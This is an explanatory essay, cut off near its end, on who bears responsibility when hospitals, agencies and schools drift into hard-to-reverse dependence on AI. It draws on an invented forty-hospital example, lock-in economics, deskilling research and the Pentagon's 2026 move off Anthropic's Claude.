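# Who is responsible when a society becomes dependent on AI without choosing to

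## The question and the terms it needs

Hospitals, companies, public agencies and individuals are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) for work that trained people used to do. Most decide separately and for sensible reasons: the software is cheaper or faster, or it catches things that a tired person misses. But together their decisions can leave a society with no practical way to do the work without AI, because the people who knew how have retired and nobody has trained their successors. A situation that is too difficult to leave is called lock-in. When nobody chose it, it is hard to say who should answer for it. Philosophers studied outcomes of this kind long before AI, such as pollution, climate change and sweatshop labour, and the political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of how people share responsibility for them. Lawyers usually ask the narrower question of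 who has to pay.

### Forty hospitals

In an invented example, a region has 40 hospitals. Each hospital buys an AI system to read medical scans, saves $0.5 million a year, and stops hiring trainee radiologists, the doctors who learn to interpret scans. The region's training programme needs at least 25 hospitals hiring trainees, so it closes when the sixteenth hospital stops. The closure costs $40 million a year, say in errors that too few doctors are left to catch. Patients bear all of this cost, and none of it appears in any hospital's budget.

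| Hospitals that have adopted | Hospitals save per year | Patients lose per year | Net result for the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $7.5 million | nothing | gain of $7.5 million |
| 16 | $8 million | $40 million | loss of $32 million |
| 40 | $20 million | $40 million | loss of $20 million |

In every row, a hospital is $0.5 million better off with the system than without it, whatever the other thirty-nine do. All the harm comes with the sixteenth adoption. Each later adoption looks harmless, because the programme has already gone and the hospital still saves $0.5 million. So all forty hospitals end up using AI, and the region is $20 million a year worse off than if none had bought it.

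The figures are made up, but the worry about training is real. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) describes systems that already detect abnormalities, measure tumours and sometimes draft a preliminary interpretation. Wu warns that doctors cannot safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong.

In the example, the two companies that built the systems are the *developers* (EU law calls them providers). The forty hospitals are *deployers*, organisations that use an AI system in their own work. The *regulator* is the public body that approved each product on its own merits. It checked whether the system read scans safely and accurately, but did not consider the future of a training programme. The *users* are the doctors who work with the systems and the patients who rely on the results. The developers also depend on suppliers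 of chips and cloud computing. A hospital has no contract with these suppliers and may not know who they are. Yet if both developers rent computing from the same company, a hospital that switches from one developer to the other still depends on that company.

### Four senses of "responsible"

"Responsible" can mean several things when we ask who is responsible for the closure. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed this in 1968 with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* quotes. The captain maintains that winter storms were responsible for the loss of the ship. A criminal court finds him responsible for negligent conduct, a civil court holds him responsible for the lost lives and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. He also had responsibilities before he sailed, meaning the duties of a captain. The story is easy to follow because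 every kind of responsibility in it, except the storms', belongs to the same man.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, turned Hart's list into a framework for cases that involve AI, in which every claim about responsibility has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". A may be an AI system, an individual or an institution. O may be an output of the system, something a person or institution decided, did or failed to do, or a consequence of any of these. "Is responsible for" can mean four things: having caused O, being to blame for O, having to pay or be punished for O, or having a task or duty with regard to O. Their worked example is a fatal collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. The case of the forty hospitals is harder because nothing malfunctions.

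It helps to specify first which event someone might be responsible for. It could be a doctor and a machine both missing a tumour, a hospital's decision to buy the machine, or the closure of the training programme. For the closure, the answer ranges from nearly everybody to nobody, depending on what "responsible" means.

Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory that counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that the condition belongs to a group that was enough to produce the result and would not have been enough without it. The programme closes once sixteen hospitals have stopped hiring, so each of the first sixteen caused the closure, the earliest as much as the last. The other twenty-four stopped too late to cause it, but they help to keep the programme shut, since any sixteen hospitals that do not hire are enough for that. The developers'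 sales and the regulator's approvals also belong to the set, because without them the hospitals would have had nothing to buy. A cause in this sense need not be the main or only one, so nearly everybody counts as a cause.

Blame requires more than this. Porter and colleagues propose that the actor must have been a cause, been able in practice to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the result, and fallen short of some duty or expected standard of care. The hospitals may still meet the second condition, even though so many others were ready to adopt that no hospital could have saved the programme by holding back. *Responsibility beyond Control* (Van de Poel and Sand, 2023) discusses a similar case. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of a substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. None of them could have prevented the poisoning alone, but it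 seems wrong to conclude that none is responsible. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that an agent may have enough control if there is at least one possible situation in which its act would have decided the outcome. Every hospital meets that condition, because each might have been the sixteenth to adopt, though Van de Poel and Sand concede that the condition may be too weak.

Ignorance is a better excuse, because a hospital that adopts early, without knowing its neighbours' plans, can hardly foresee the closure. The fifteenth hospital to adopt, after a public warning from the programme's director, probably can. Even then, it is unclear what standard it broke by buying an approved product that served its own patients well, whereas tipping something noxious into a lake is careless whatever other people do. The developers were better placed to foresee the closure. Two companies share forty customers,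 so at least one has twenty or more. That company could tell from its own orders that enough hospitals had adopted to close the programme, if it knew that its customers were giving up trainees and how many the programme could spare. On the facts given in the example, then, hardly anybody is to blame, but a few more facts about who knew what could change that.

People who are not to blame may still be accountable. Van de Poel and Sand separate blameworthiness from accountability, an obligation to explain one's part in what happened, for which they require only a reasonable suspicion that the agent had control. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and treats the duty to justify one's conduct to those it affects as a dimension of responsibility in its own right. Patients can fairly ask each hospital's board why it stopped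 hiring, and the board owes them an answer. "It saved money and the regulator had approved the product" may be a reasonable one.

In common-law countries, the usual way to make someone pay for harm is a negligence claim. According to Porter and colleagues, the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covers. It is hard to see how a hospital would owe the region's future patients a legal duty to keep hiring trainees. Without that duty, the claim fails and the patients bear the $40 million themselves.

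The law can deal with a single missed tumour much more easily, but it may put too much of the blame on one person. Porter and colleagues describe how the clinician nearest to the patient can become a "liability sink", absorbing the legal consequences of other people's choices because they are the easiest person to sue. They cite the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car killed in Arizona in 2018. The car's safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. The region's last radiologists could likewise be held individually responsible for errors that a larger and better-trained profession would have caught.

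The remaining sense of responsibility is having the task. Each party in the example had tasks and, as far as anyone can tell, performed them. The hospitals treated patients within a budget, the developers built systems that worked, the regulator examined products, and the doctors read scans. The programme's director had the task of running it but no power to make a hospital hire. Nobody had the task of counting how many hospitals were still hiring and of acting when the number fell towards 25. So nobody was responsible in this sense either, but unlike the absence of blame, this is a gap people can fill by giving somebody the task.

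### Looking back and looking forward

*Backward-looking responsibility* means being answerable for something that has happened, and it takes the form of blame, punishment or compensation. *Forward-looking responsibility* means having the task of bringing something about or preventing it. Van de Poel and Sand define it as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about, and they take their account of "seeing to it" from the political philosopher Robert Goodin. The agent must make sure that some process is at work that will produce the result, check from time to time that it is still working, and repair or replace it when it is not. The agent need not do the work in person or succeed in every case. A transport company director who hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and has them inspected has fulfilled the responsibility for passengers' safety, even if a storm then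 causes an accident.

Keeping the programme going in the region would have meant knowing that it needed 25 hospitals, keeping a list of those still hiring, and acting when the list grew short, for example by paying a few hospitals to keep hiring. A clerk could make the list in a morning. Acting on it takes money or authority over other hospitals, and no single hospital has much of either.

We can ask whether somebody had a forward-looking responsibility in the past, provided that, as van de Poel and Sand point out, we judge from a standpoint at which the outcome was still open. Tense therefore does not distinguish the two kinds of responsibility. The question is who had the task of keeping a way out open while at least 25 hospitals were still hiring, and who has that task now. A way out is a practical ability to return to having doctors read scans, within a time and at a cost the region could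 bear. Somebody "had the task" if they ought to have taken it on, or if others ought to have assigned it to them, even though it appeared in nobody's job description.

The two halves of the question may have different answers, because the closure changed the task. Before it, keeping one more hospital hiring was enough. Afterwards, 25 hospitals have to start hiring again together. Even if that took away each hospital's whole saving, they would give up a total of $12.5 million a year to spare patients a loss of $40 million. That is clearly worth doing, but a hospital that tried it alone would lose $0.5 million a year and achieve nothing.

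Van de Poel and Sand propose that others may ascribe a forward-looking responsibility to an agent only if the agent knows a feasible way to bring about the result and can supervise the process well enough to secure it in normal circumstances. A health ministry with a budget might meet this condition, but a lone hospital does not. They add that people sometimes take on a responsibility first and acquire the means later, like a resident who worries about dangerous traffic and runs for the city council to gain power over the roads. Buddeberg, drawing on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, holds that all members of a society share a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them, and make sure that somebody gets the task of dealing with them. That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't settle who should start the discussion, and forty hospitals, two developers and a regulator can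 each wait for one of the others to do so.

### Why not the AI?

Most philosophers reject the common first answer that the AI is responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) reports that most deny that current computers are moral agents in a sense that would make them responsible, and Buddeberg still describes this as the majority position. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does, and add that no legal system recognises one as a person. The handbook chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues from the purpose of blame that there is no point in condemning something that condemnation cannot affect.

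*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet 2026) argues that responsibility for what language models do stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. Keshet reasons that a responsible agent must commit itself to its actions and take them as its own, which requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A language model, on this account, computes probabilities for the next piece of text and draws from them at random, which is not choosing, and the text gets any meaning it has from the people who read it. Keshet describes training as the prediction of human text, with no sampling involved, but developers now also train models on outputs that the models themselves have sampled. Philosophers of mind have also long disputed whether the meaning of a machine's output must always come from people.

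Some disagree. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that an entity without any experiences could act intentionally, possess moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons, and so could in principle be morally responsible. Semler does not claim that existing systems have reached that point. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, would call artificial agents accountable but not responsible, much as people correct a dog without thinking it guilty. Mälardalen University's *Who is responsible when AI goes wrong* presents research concluding that developers should design AI systems to share responsibility with people.

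Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that others were at fault.

The dispute about machine agency hardly matters in the case of the forty hospitals, because their AI systems would not be to blame even if they could bear blame. The systems read scans, as the hospitals bought them to do. The hospitals' managers and boards closed the training programme through their decisions about hiring.

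## How reliance on AI becomes hard to undo

Since the 1980s, economists have studied how separate choices by many buyers can commit a whole market to one technology. The best-known model comes from W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive one at a time. Each adopter gets a private benefit, which depends on taste, and a bonus for every earlier adopter of the same technology. The model includes this bonus because many technologies improve with use, as makers learn from experience and more people know how to work with them.

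Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters. Half the adopters value B at 10 and A at 8, the other half value A at 10 and B at 8, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds a bonus of 0.1 to its value. At first people follow their own taste. If 30 people have chosen A and 15 have chosen B, someone who prefers B gets 8 + 3 = 11 from A and 10 + 1.5 = 11.5 from B, and so picks B. Once A has 40 adopters and B still has 15, A is worth 12 to that person, so even people who prefer B pick A. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the general rule that this happens when the lead exceeds the difference in taste divided by the bonus, which here is 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20. From then on every new adopter chooses A, and its lead can only grow.

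Arthur treats the order in which people arrive as random, so the lead moves up and down like the winnings of a gambler betting on coin tosses until it passes 20 in either direction. With these numbers, that takes about 400 adopters on average. Nobody can tell beforehand which technology will win, and the one most people prefer can lose. If 52% of adopters prefer B, A still takes the market about one time in six. Adopters in this version do not look ahead. Arthur finds that lock-in can get worse if they do, because people may choose a technology merely because they expect others to.

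*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) explains why small subsidies stop working after lock-in. In its example, when technology A leads technology B by 25, a subsidy of 1 for choosing B is enough to win back the people who prefer B. When A leads by 100, the subsidy has to be more than 8. A government that waits therefore has to pay more, and Arthur warns that a subsidy big enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winner instead of restoring a balance.

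Each of the forty hospitals in the earlier example saves the same amount however many others adopt, so they get no such bonus from one another. They become locked in because the option they leave behind disappears once too few of them use it. Real adopters of AI probably face both effects, since the AI gets better and doing without it gets harder as more people use it.

### The keyboard, and whether anybody made a mistake

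Economists call an outcome path-dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events, including small or accidental ones. They often use the QWERTY keyboard as an example. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the letters of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and rival machines without type bars offered a more sensible layout. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering removed the need for a layout that prevented jams.

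David attributes this to touch typing, which people first learned on Remington's layout in the late 1880s. A typewriter was now worth little without a typist who knew its keys. As more typists learned QWERTY, more offices bought QWERTY machines, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. Retraining typists was expensive, so manufacturers, who could move the keys cheaply, adapted the machines to the people. Few employers had a reason to pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. A hospital that trains radiologists has the same problem, since nearby hospitals can hire them afterwards. David says the whole system of makers, buyers, typists and typing schools "was nobody's design".

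David also thought that the market had settled on the wrong keyboard. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on a layout patented by August Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. If they are right, QWERTY's history shows that an early lead can last, but it doesn't show that anyone is worse off as a result.

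Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, separate three degrees of path dependence and illustrate them with VHS and Beta, two rival home video formats. In the first degree, the formats are equally good and one happens to win, so the early choices have lasting effects but do no harm. In the second, Beta turns out to be better but nobody could have known it at the time, so people may regret the result but made no mistake. In the third, people know that Beta is better and have a feasible way of getting it, but still end up with VHS. That might happen if most buyers prefer Beta but don't know that the others do too. The distinction matters for responsibility because only the third degree is a mistake that somebody could have prevented. Liebowitz and Margolis think it is rare, since people who stand to lose from a bad outcome have a reason to look for a way round it.

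The closure of the training programme in the hospitals' region is a second-degree case while nobody knows how many hospitals the programme needs. It becomes a third-degree case once somebody knows and has a workable way to keep enough of them hiring. Evidence about how AI affects human skill can therefore change who is responsible, even if it changes nothing else.

Whether there is a workable way is harder to settle. Liebowitz and Margolis count the cost of reaching an agreement like any other cost, so if coordination would cost more than it gained, no better outcome was available. But that cost depends on who is trying to reach the agreement. Forty hospitals might never finish bargaining with one another, while a health ministry could write a rule and fund it from one budget. Whether the closure was avoidable may therefore depend on whether anyone had already set up a body that could act.

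### Changing from one AI to another

An organisation can leave an AI system by replacing it with another company's (*vendor exit*) or by having people do the work again without AI (*AI exit*). Most economic research on lock-in concerns vendor exit, which faces fairly ordinary obstacles.

Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists the main *switching costs*, meaning what a user loses by changing systems. A new provider does not have the user's past conversations or the personalisation built on them. Engineers have to set up AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) and their permissions again, reconnect the AI to other software, and rewrite instructions and tests tuned to the old model's behaviour.

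Taboga looks for switching costs in data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which only their owners can run, handled about 80% of the traffic. They cost about six times as much as open models that performed roughly 90% as well. Users were evidently paying for something other than performance, perhaps reliability or avoiding the trouble of switching.

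The share of OpenRouter's traffic carried by closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. The laboratories' own traffic nearly tripled over those months, but total traffic grew almost eightfold, so most of the change came from new traffic going to other models. We cannot tell from the shares alone how many existing customers switched. Some did, including the startup Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. OpenRouter makes changing models unusually easy, so a hospital that has connected an AI system to its patient records should expect more trouble switching than these users had.

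A new vendor may also depend on the same suppliers as the old one, as in the hospitals' region. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing companies' models may share a chip maker or the platform they use to reach customers, as well as a cloud service. Taboga's figures suggest that competition among models and dependence on a chip maker can grow together. While the four laboratories were losing share on OpenRouter, the revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

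### Losing the skill

Giving up AI requires people who can do the work without it, and skills fade without practice. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out possible growths on the screen. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after, 1,443 examinations in all. The 19 experienced doctors who did them found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards, a relative fall of about 21%.

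This result is worrying, but the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall. The doctors were also still using AI for other patients, so the study cannot show how they would perform if they lost it altogether, or how soon their old performance would return.

An experiment with students suggests that AI can also hinder people from learning a skill in the first place. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) describes how Bastani and colleagues gave some students unrestricted use of the language model GPT-4 during four 90-minute practice sessions. In a later exam without AI, these students scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did not score lower. This may matter more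 to the region's hospitals than the Polish result, because trainees who let AI answer for them may never acquire the skills that older doctors risk losing.

Losing a skill is not always bad. Few people regret that engineers no longer use slide rules, and time saved on one task can go into getting better at another. The loss turns into lock-in when people need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes, or might need it again if the AI failed or became too expensive.

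### A simulation of lost skill

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such losses might add up across a society. It follows human skill, H, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The part before the minus sign is learning, and the part after it is forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so learning stops when they delegate everything (D = 1). They also learn faster if they already have some skill. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, set to 0.01, lets people with no skill learn a little. In a second equation, delegation grows when the AI is more capable than people, and also because people copy one another.

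Park and colleagues simulated 100 people with AI of varying capability, where 1 is the level of a human expert. When AI capability was below 0.80, human skill settled above 0.80. It settled at 0.59 when AI capability was 0.85, at 0.16 when AI capability was 0.90, and at 0.05 when AI capability was 0.95. A small improvement in the AI near 0.85 therefore caused a large drop in human skill. With different assumptions about learning, forgetting and imitation, the threshold for this drop ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

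They also tested making people do some tasks without AI. With AI at 0.90, requiring this for 20% of tasks raised human skill from 0.159 to 0.305. That is 92% more skill, as Park and colleagues report, but still less than a third of full skill. Even a 40% requirement raised it only to 0.528. AI failures had a similar effect because they forced people to practise. Skill was 0.127 with AI that never failed and 0.346 with AI that was unavailable a quarter of the time.

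All these figures come from simulation. Nobody has observed the threshold in a real society, and Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis. They set the speed of forgetting from real studies, including the one in Poland, but used only one result from each of four fields. With one number to explain and one constant to adjust, the model was bound to fit. They also fitted it to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The fit is close, but many other things changed in schools over the two decades covered, and they accept that the data cannot establish a cause.

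Park and colleagues' claim about recovery deserves even more caution. They write that a society which had delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to get it back. Recovery is slow because, in their model, with no AI in use, people at half of full skill learn about 25 times as fast as people who start from zero. But every medical student starts from zero and learns to read scans within a few years, with the help of teachers, patients and textbooks. Such slow learning is more plausible in a society that has also lost its teachers. When Park and colleagues varied ε, which represents how much of the capacity to relearn survives, recovery took 28 units of the model's time if much had survived and 78 if little had. They conclude that policy should protect training programmes, apprenticeships and written documentation, which is good advice even if the threshold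 turns out not to exist.

### When the alternative closes or becomes too small

Training can decline without anyone losing a job. Marciniak reports that Dauth and colleagues (2021) found industrial robots in Germany displaced manufacturing work without a comparable fall in total local employment. Part of the adjustment came from fewer young people entering the industry. An employer that stops recruiting beginners avoids the conflict that redundancies would cause, and may not notice the lost training until its older staff retire.

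An organization can also take on more work than its old methods can handle. Suppose the engineers at a software company switch from writing code line by line to directing and reviewing AI agents, and each produces ten times as much code. Even if they kept all their skills, they could not write that much by hand, and the company could hardly hire ten times as many engineers. The gap in useful software would probably be smaller, since more code does not always make software more useful. But if the company had planned its products around the higher output, it could not return to its old methods without dropping some of those plans.

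### Do AI agents make it easier to leave?

Some researchers expect AI to reduce lock-in, because agents can do much of the work of moving from one system to another. Klein and Wieczorek, who founded a company in this business, argue in *The Headless Firm* (2026) that agents can write the connections between programs, repair them when something changes, and convert data between formats. They also expect programs to connect through shared standards, which would leave fewer links to maintain. Connecting every program directly to every other takes 45 links for 10 programs and 780 for 40. If each program connects once to a common standard, 10 or 40 links are enough, and replacing a program means replacing only one link.

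Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that a company that builds its own business software with AI agents owns the code, so it no longer depends on a software vendor's data formats and prices. It depends on the provider of the agents instead, but Klotz considers this a milder form of lock-in because several providers offer similar agents and the company keeps its code if it switches.

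Both arguments are mainly theoretical and hold only under certain conditions. Klein and Wieczorek concede that their savings disappear if a company gains control of the shared standard, or if checking the agents' work becomes too expensive when many systems are involved. Klotz notes that established vendors are adding their own AI features that make their products harder to leave. Even so, the argument is plausible. Agents are well suited to moving data and rebuilding connections, and OpenRouter's traffic suggests that users will try other models if they are good and cheap enough.

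But this is all about vendor exit. An agent that moves a hospital's records from one scan-reading system to another doesn't give the hospital any more radiologists. Easier vendor exit may even make AI exit less likely. If a hospital can change developers within a week, it has less to fear from any one of them going bankrupt or raising its prices, so it has less reason to pay for doctors as a fallback. The hospital would also be relying on AI to make the switch.

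AI could also help people stop relying on AI, if somebody wanted it to. The students who got hints instead of answers did as well in their exam as those who had practised without AI, so a system that requires trainees to enter their opinion before it shows its output might preserve a skill that the usual product erodes. Agents can also write ordinary software that runs without AI. But cheap switching alone will not bring this about. A hospital would have to ask for a slower system that makes its doctors practise, and pay for the extra time, even though neighbouring hospitals might get most of the benefit.

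## What it means to keep reliance reversible and under oversight

A hospital manager in the example region could truthfully call the scan-reading system reversible, meaning that the hospital can leave the company that supplies it by cancelling the contract at thirty days' notice. The director of the closed training programme could also truthfully call it irreversible, meaning that the region cannot go back to reading scans without AI, because it will not have enough doctors to do the work for many years.

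*Reversibility* is the practical ability to leave an arrangement within a stated time and at a stated cost. Anyone who claims that reliance is reversible should therefore specify what people would be leaving, what they would use instead, how long the change would take, what it would cost and who would bear the burden. The time matters because some reasons for leaving come without notice. A hospital that needs six months to change suppliers can cope with a price rise but not with a supplier's sudden bankruptcy. Who bears the burden matters because a hospital can save money on the change by making patients wait longer for their results.

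### Three levels of leaving

Once many organisations use a system, training, budgets, laws and markets adapt to it. People may want to undo those changes as well as leave a vendor or stop using AI.

| Level | What the region leaves | What it uses instead | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor exit | One company's scan reader | Another company's scan reader | A new contract, new connections to patient records, staff who learn the new system's errors |
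| AI exit | Scan reading by AI | Scan reading by doctors | Enough radiologists with enough time |
| Undoing the wider arrangement | Budgets, rules and careers that assume AI | Ones that also work without it | A reopened programme, teachers, 25 hospitals hiring trainees at once |

A hospital can leave an AI vendor on its own. It can also stop using AI altogether, but only while it can still hire doctors to do the work instead. No single hospital can reverse society's wider dependence on AI.

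Returning to doctors could be slow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the region needs 200 radiologists to do without AI and has 80 left, of whom 5 retire each year. It reopens its training programme, and the first class of 20 graduates after five years, followed by another 20 each year. When the first class graduates, the region has 75 radiologists. The number then grows by 15 a year and passes 200 in the fourteenth year. Hiring from elsewhere would be faster, but only if other regions have kept training doctors, so a region's ability to stop relying on AI may depend on its neighbours having adopted it more slowly.

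People can delegate a great deal without losing control of the wider arrangement. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse far more extreme outcomes, including a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and they do not count delegation by itself as such a loss. People who delegate may still have the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a civilisation recovering from collapse need not rebuild its former institutions. Similarly, instead of restoring its old programme, the region might train fewer radiologists in a new way and still be able to do without AI for the most urgent scans.

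### The Pentagon changes its supplier

A contract can give a hospital the right to stop using a system, but its ability to stop depends on staff, spare capacity and a replacement that works. Some laws therefore require firms to plan an exit in advance. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) decided to stop using the products of the AI company Anthropic, which it had the right to do but found difficult in practice.

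Anthropic's language model Claude was the first frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) on the US government's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). In March 2026 it was still the only one on the Pentagon's classified systems (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). The military was using it in the war with Iran, mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports.

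Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by February 27, and it refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, a label the government had typically reserved for foreign adversaries, and set a six-month period for removing its products.

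That period ended on August 27, but Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that the deadline moved to September 2 and then to September 29. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, had issued a 180-day order in March and a nearly identical one in April, which restarted the 180 days. Alper's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that Davies also allowed exemptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists". The Pentagon had the right to stop using Claude for that work too, but the exemptions allowed for the possibility that it couldn't.

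Installing another model was the quick part of replacing Claude at the Pentagon. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, called the swap simple in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* But any replacement had to pass security reviews, and installing even Microsoft Office at the department can take months, according to Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official. Kahn also worried that people who had learned from experience where Claude went wrong might keep checking for its mistakes while the new model made different ones.

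The orders took time to reach everyone. The Air Force issued its own, less than a page long, on May 21. On July 9 its research laboratory told contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products, report it by August 1 and remove it by September 1. Breaking Defense points out that even finding these uses is difficult, because software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses relies on Claude.

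On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven, a Palantir platform for analysing intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But the BBC's sources, including former military personnel and contractors, said Claude had been in active use for data analysis only the week before (hronika.info, 2026, *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту*, a Russian account of the BBC's story).

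These accounts are hard to reconcile because Claude's role on Maven was to analyse data, as 정 (2026) notes in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report on the same story. Michael was wrong about Maven if that is the system the BBC's sources meant, but if they meant another, Claude may have been doing part of the last 10%. Michael was also defending a policy he had helped to make. On either account, the Pentagon took about seven months to leave one vendor, a month longer than Hegseth had planned.

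Courts have disagreed about whether the Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic, but the Pentagon's right to change suppliers was never in doubt. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the blacklisting and left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under another law. In late November Morse still expected the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

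Michael admitted that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", since any model might fall behind its rivals. That is a good argument for using several vendors. Relying on one model also helps explain the delay, because the Pentagon had to clear the replacements for classified work while it was removing Claude. Seven months isn't a reliable forecast for a hospital, though. A hospital's security reviews are probably quicker, but it can't order its suppliers to cooperate, and several large AI companies are unlikely to compete for its business.

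The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI, so we can learn little from its experience about giving up AI altogether. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal at the end of August. In September one official described refusing to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. The department was probably becoming more dependent on AI, even as it became less dependent on one company.

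Doing without AI would have been much harder. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, using AI for analysis that used to take days. Analysts who did this work before Claude arrived in late 2024 probably still know how. But there would be too few of them to keep up that pace, so the military would have to find many more analysts or strike fewer targets.

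### Schools that switch AI off

The two largest US school districts tried to partly withdraw from AI use in September 2026. New York City banned AI for students through eighth grade for the coming school year (Associated Press, *NYC, the nation's largest school system, bans AI for students*, 2026). The ban affects nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the district's total (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, 2026). Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students.

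The districts could do this at short notice because ChatGPT was less than four years old and teachers still knew how to run a lesson without it. Their withdrawal is still incomplete, because New York's ban applies to students but not to their teachers, and a district has little control over what students do on their own phones. Klein (2026) reports in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that turning off generative AI for a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible.

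It is also unclear whether the bans will last. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, recalls that Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York blocked it a month later. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it, and by August Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy. A school can teach without AI fairly easily but may struggle to keep doing so while everyone around it uses AI.

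### What an exit is worth

Keeping a way out costs money, and most organisations that pay for one will never use it. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) why it can still be worth paying for. They considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how much people will value it later. Nobody can undo the development, but an area left alone can still be developed next year. Arrow and Fisher showed that the chance to learn more is a reason to delay the irreversible choice, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*.

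Suppose that adopting an AI system brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 20 with probability 0.3. On average, adoption is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

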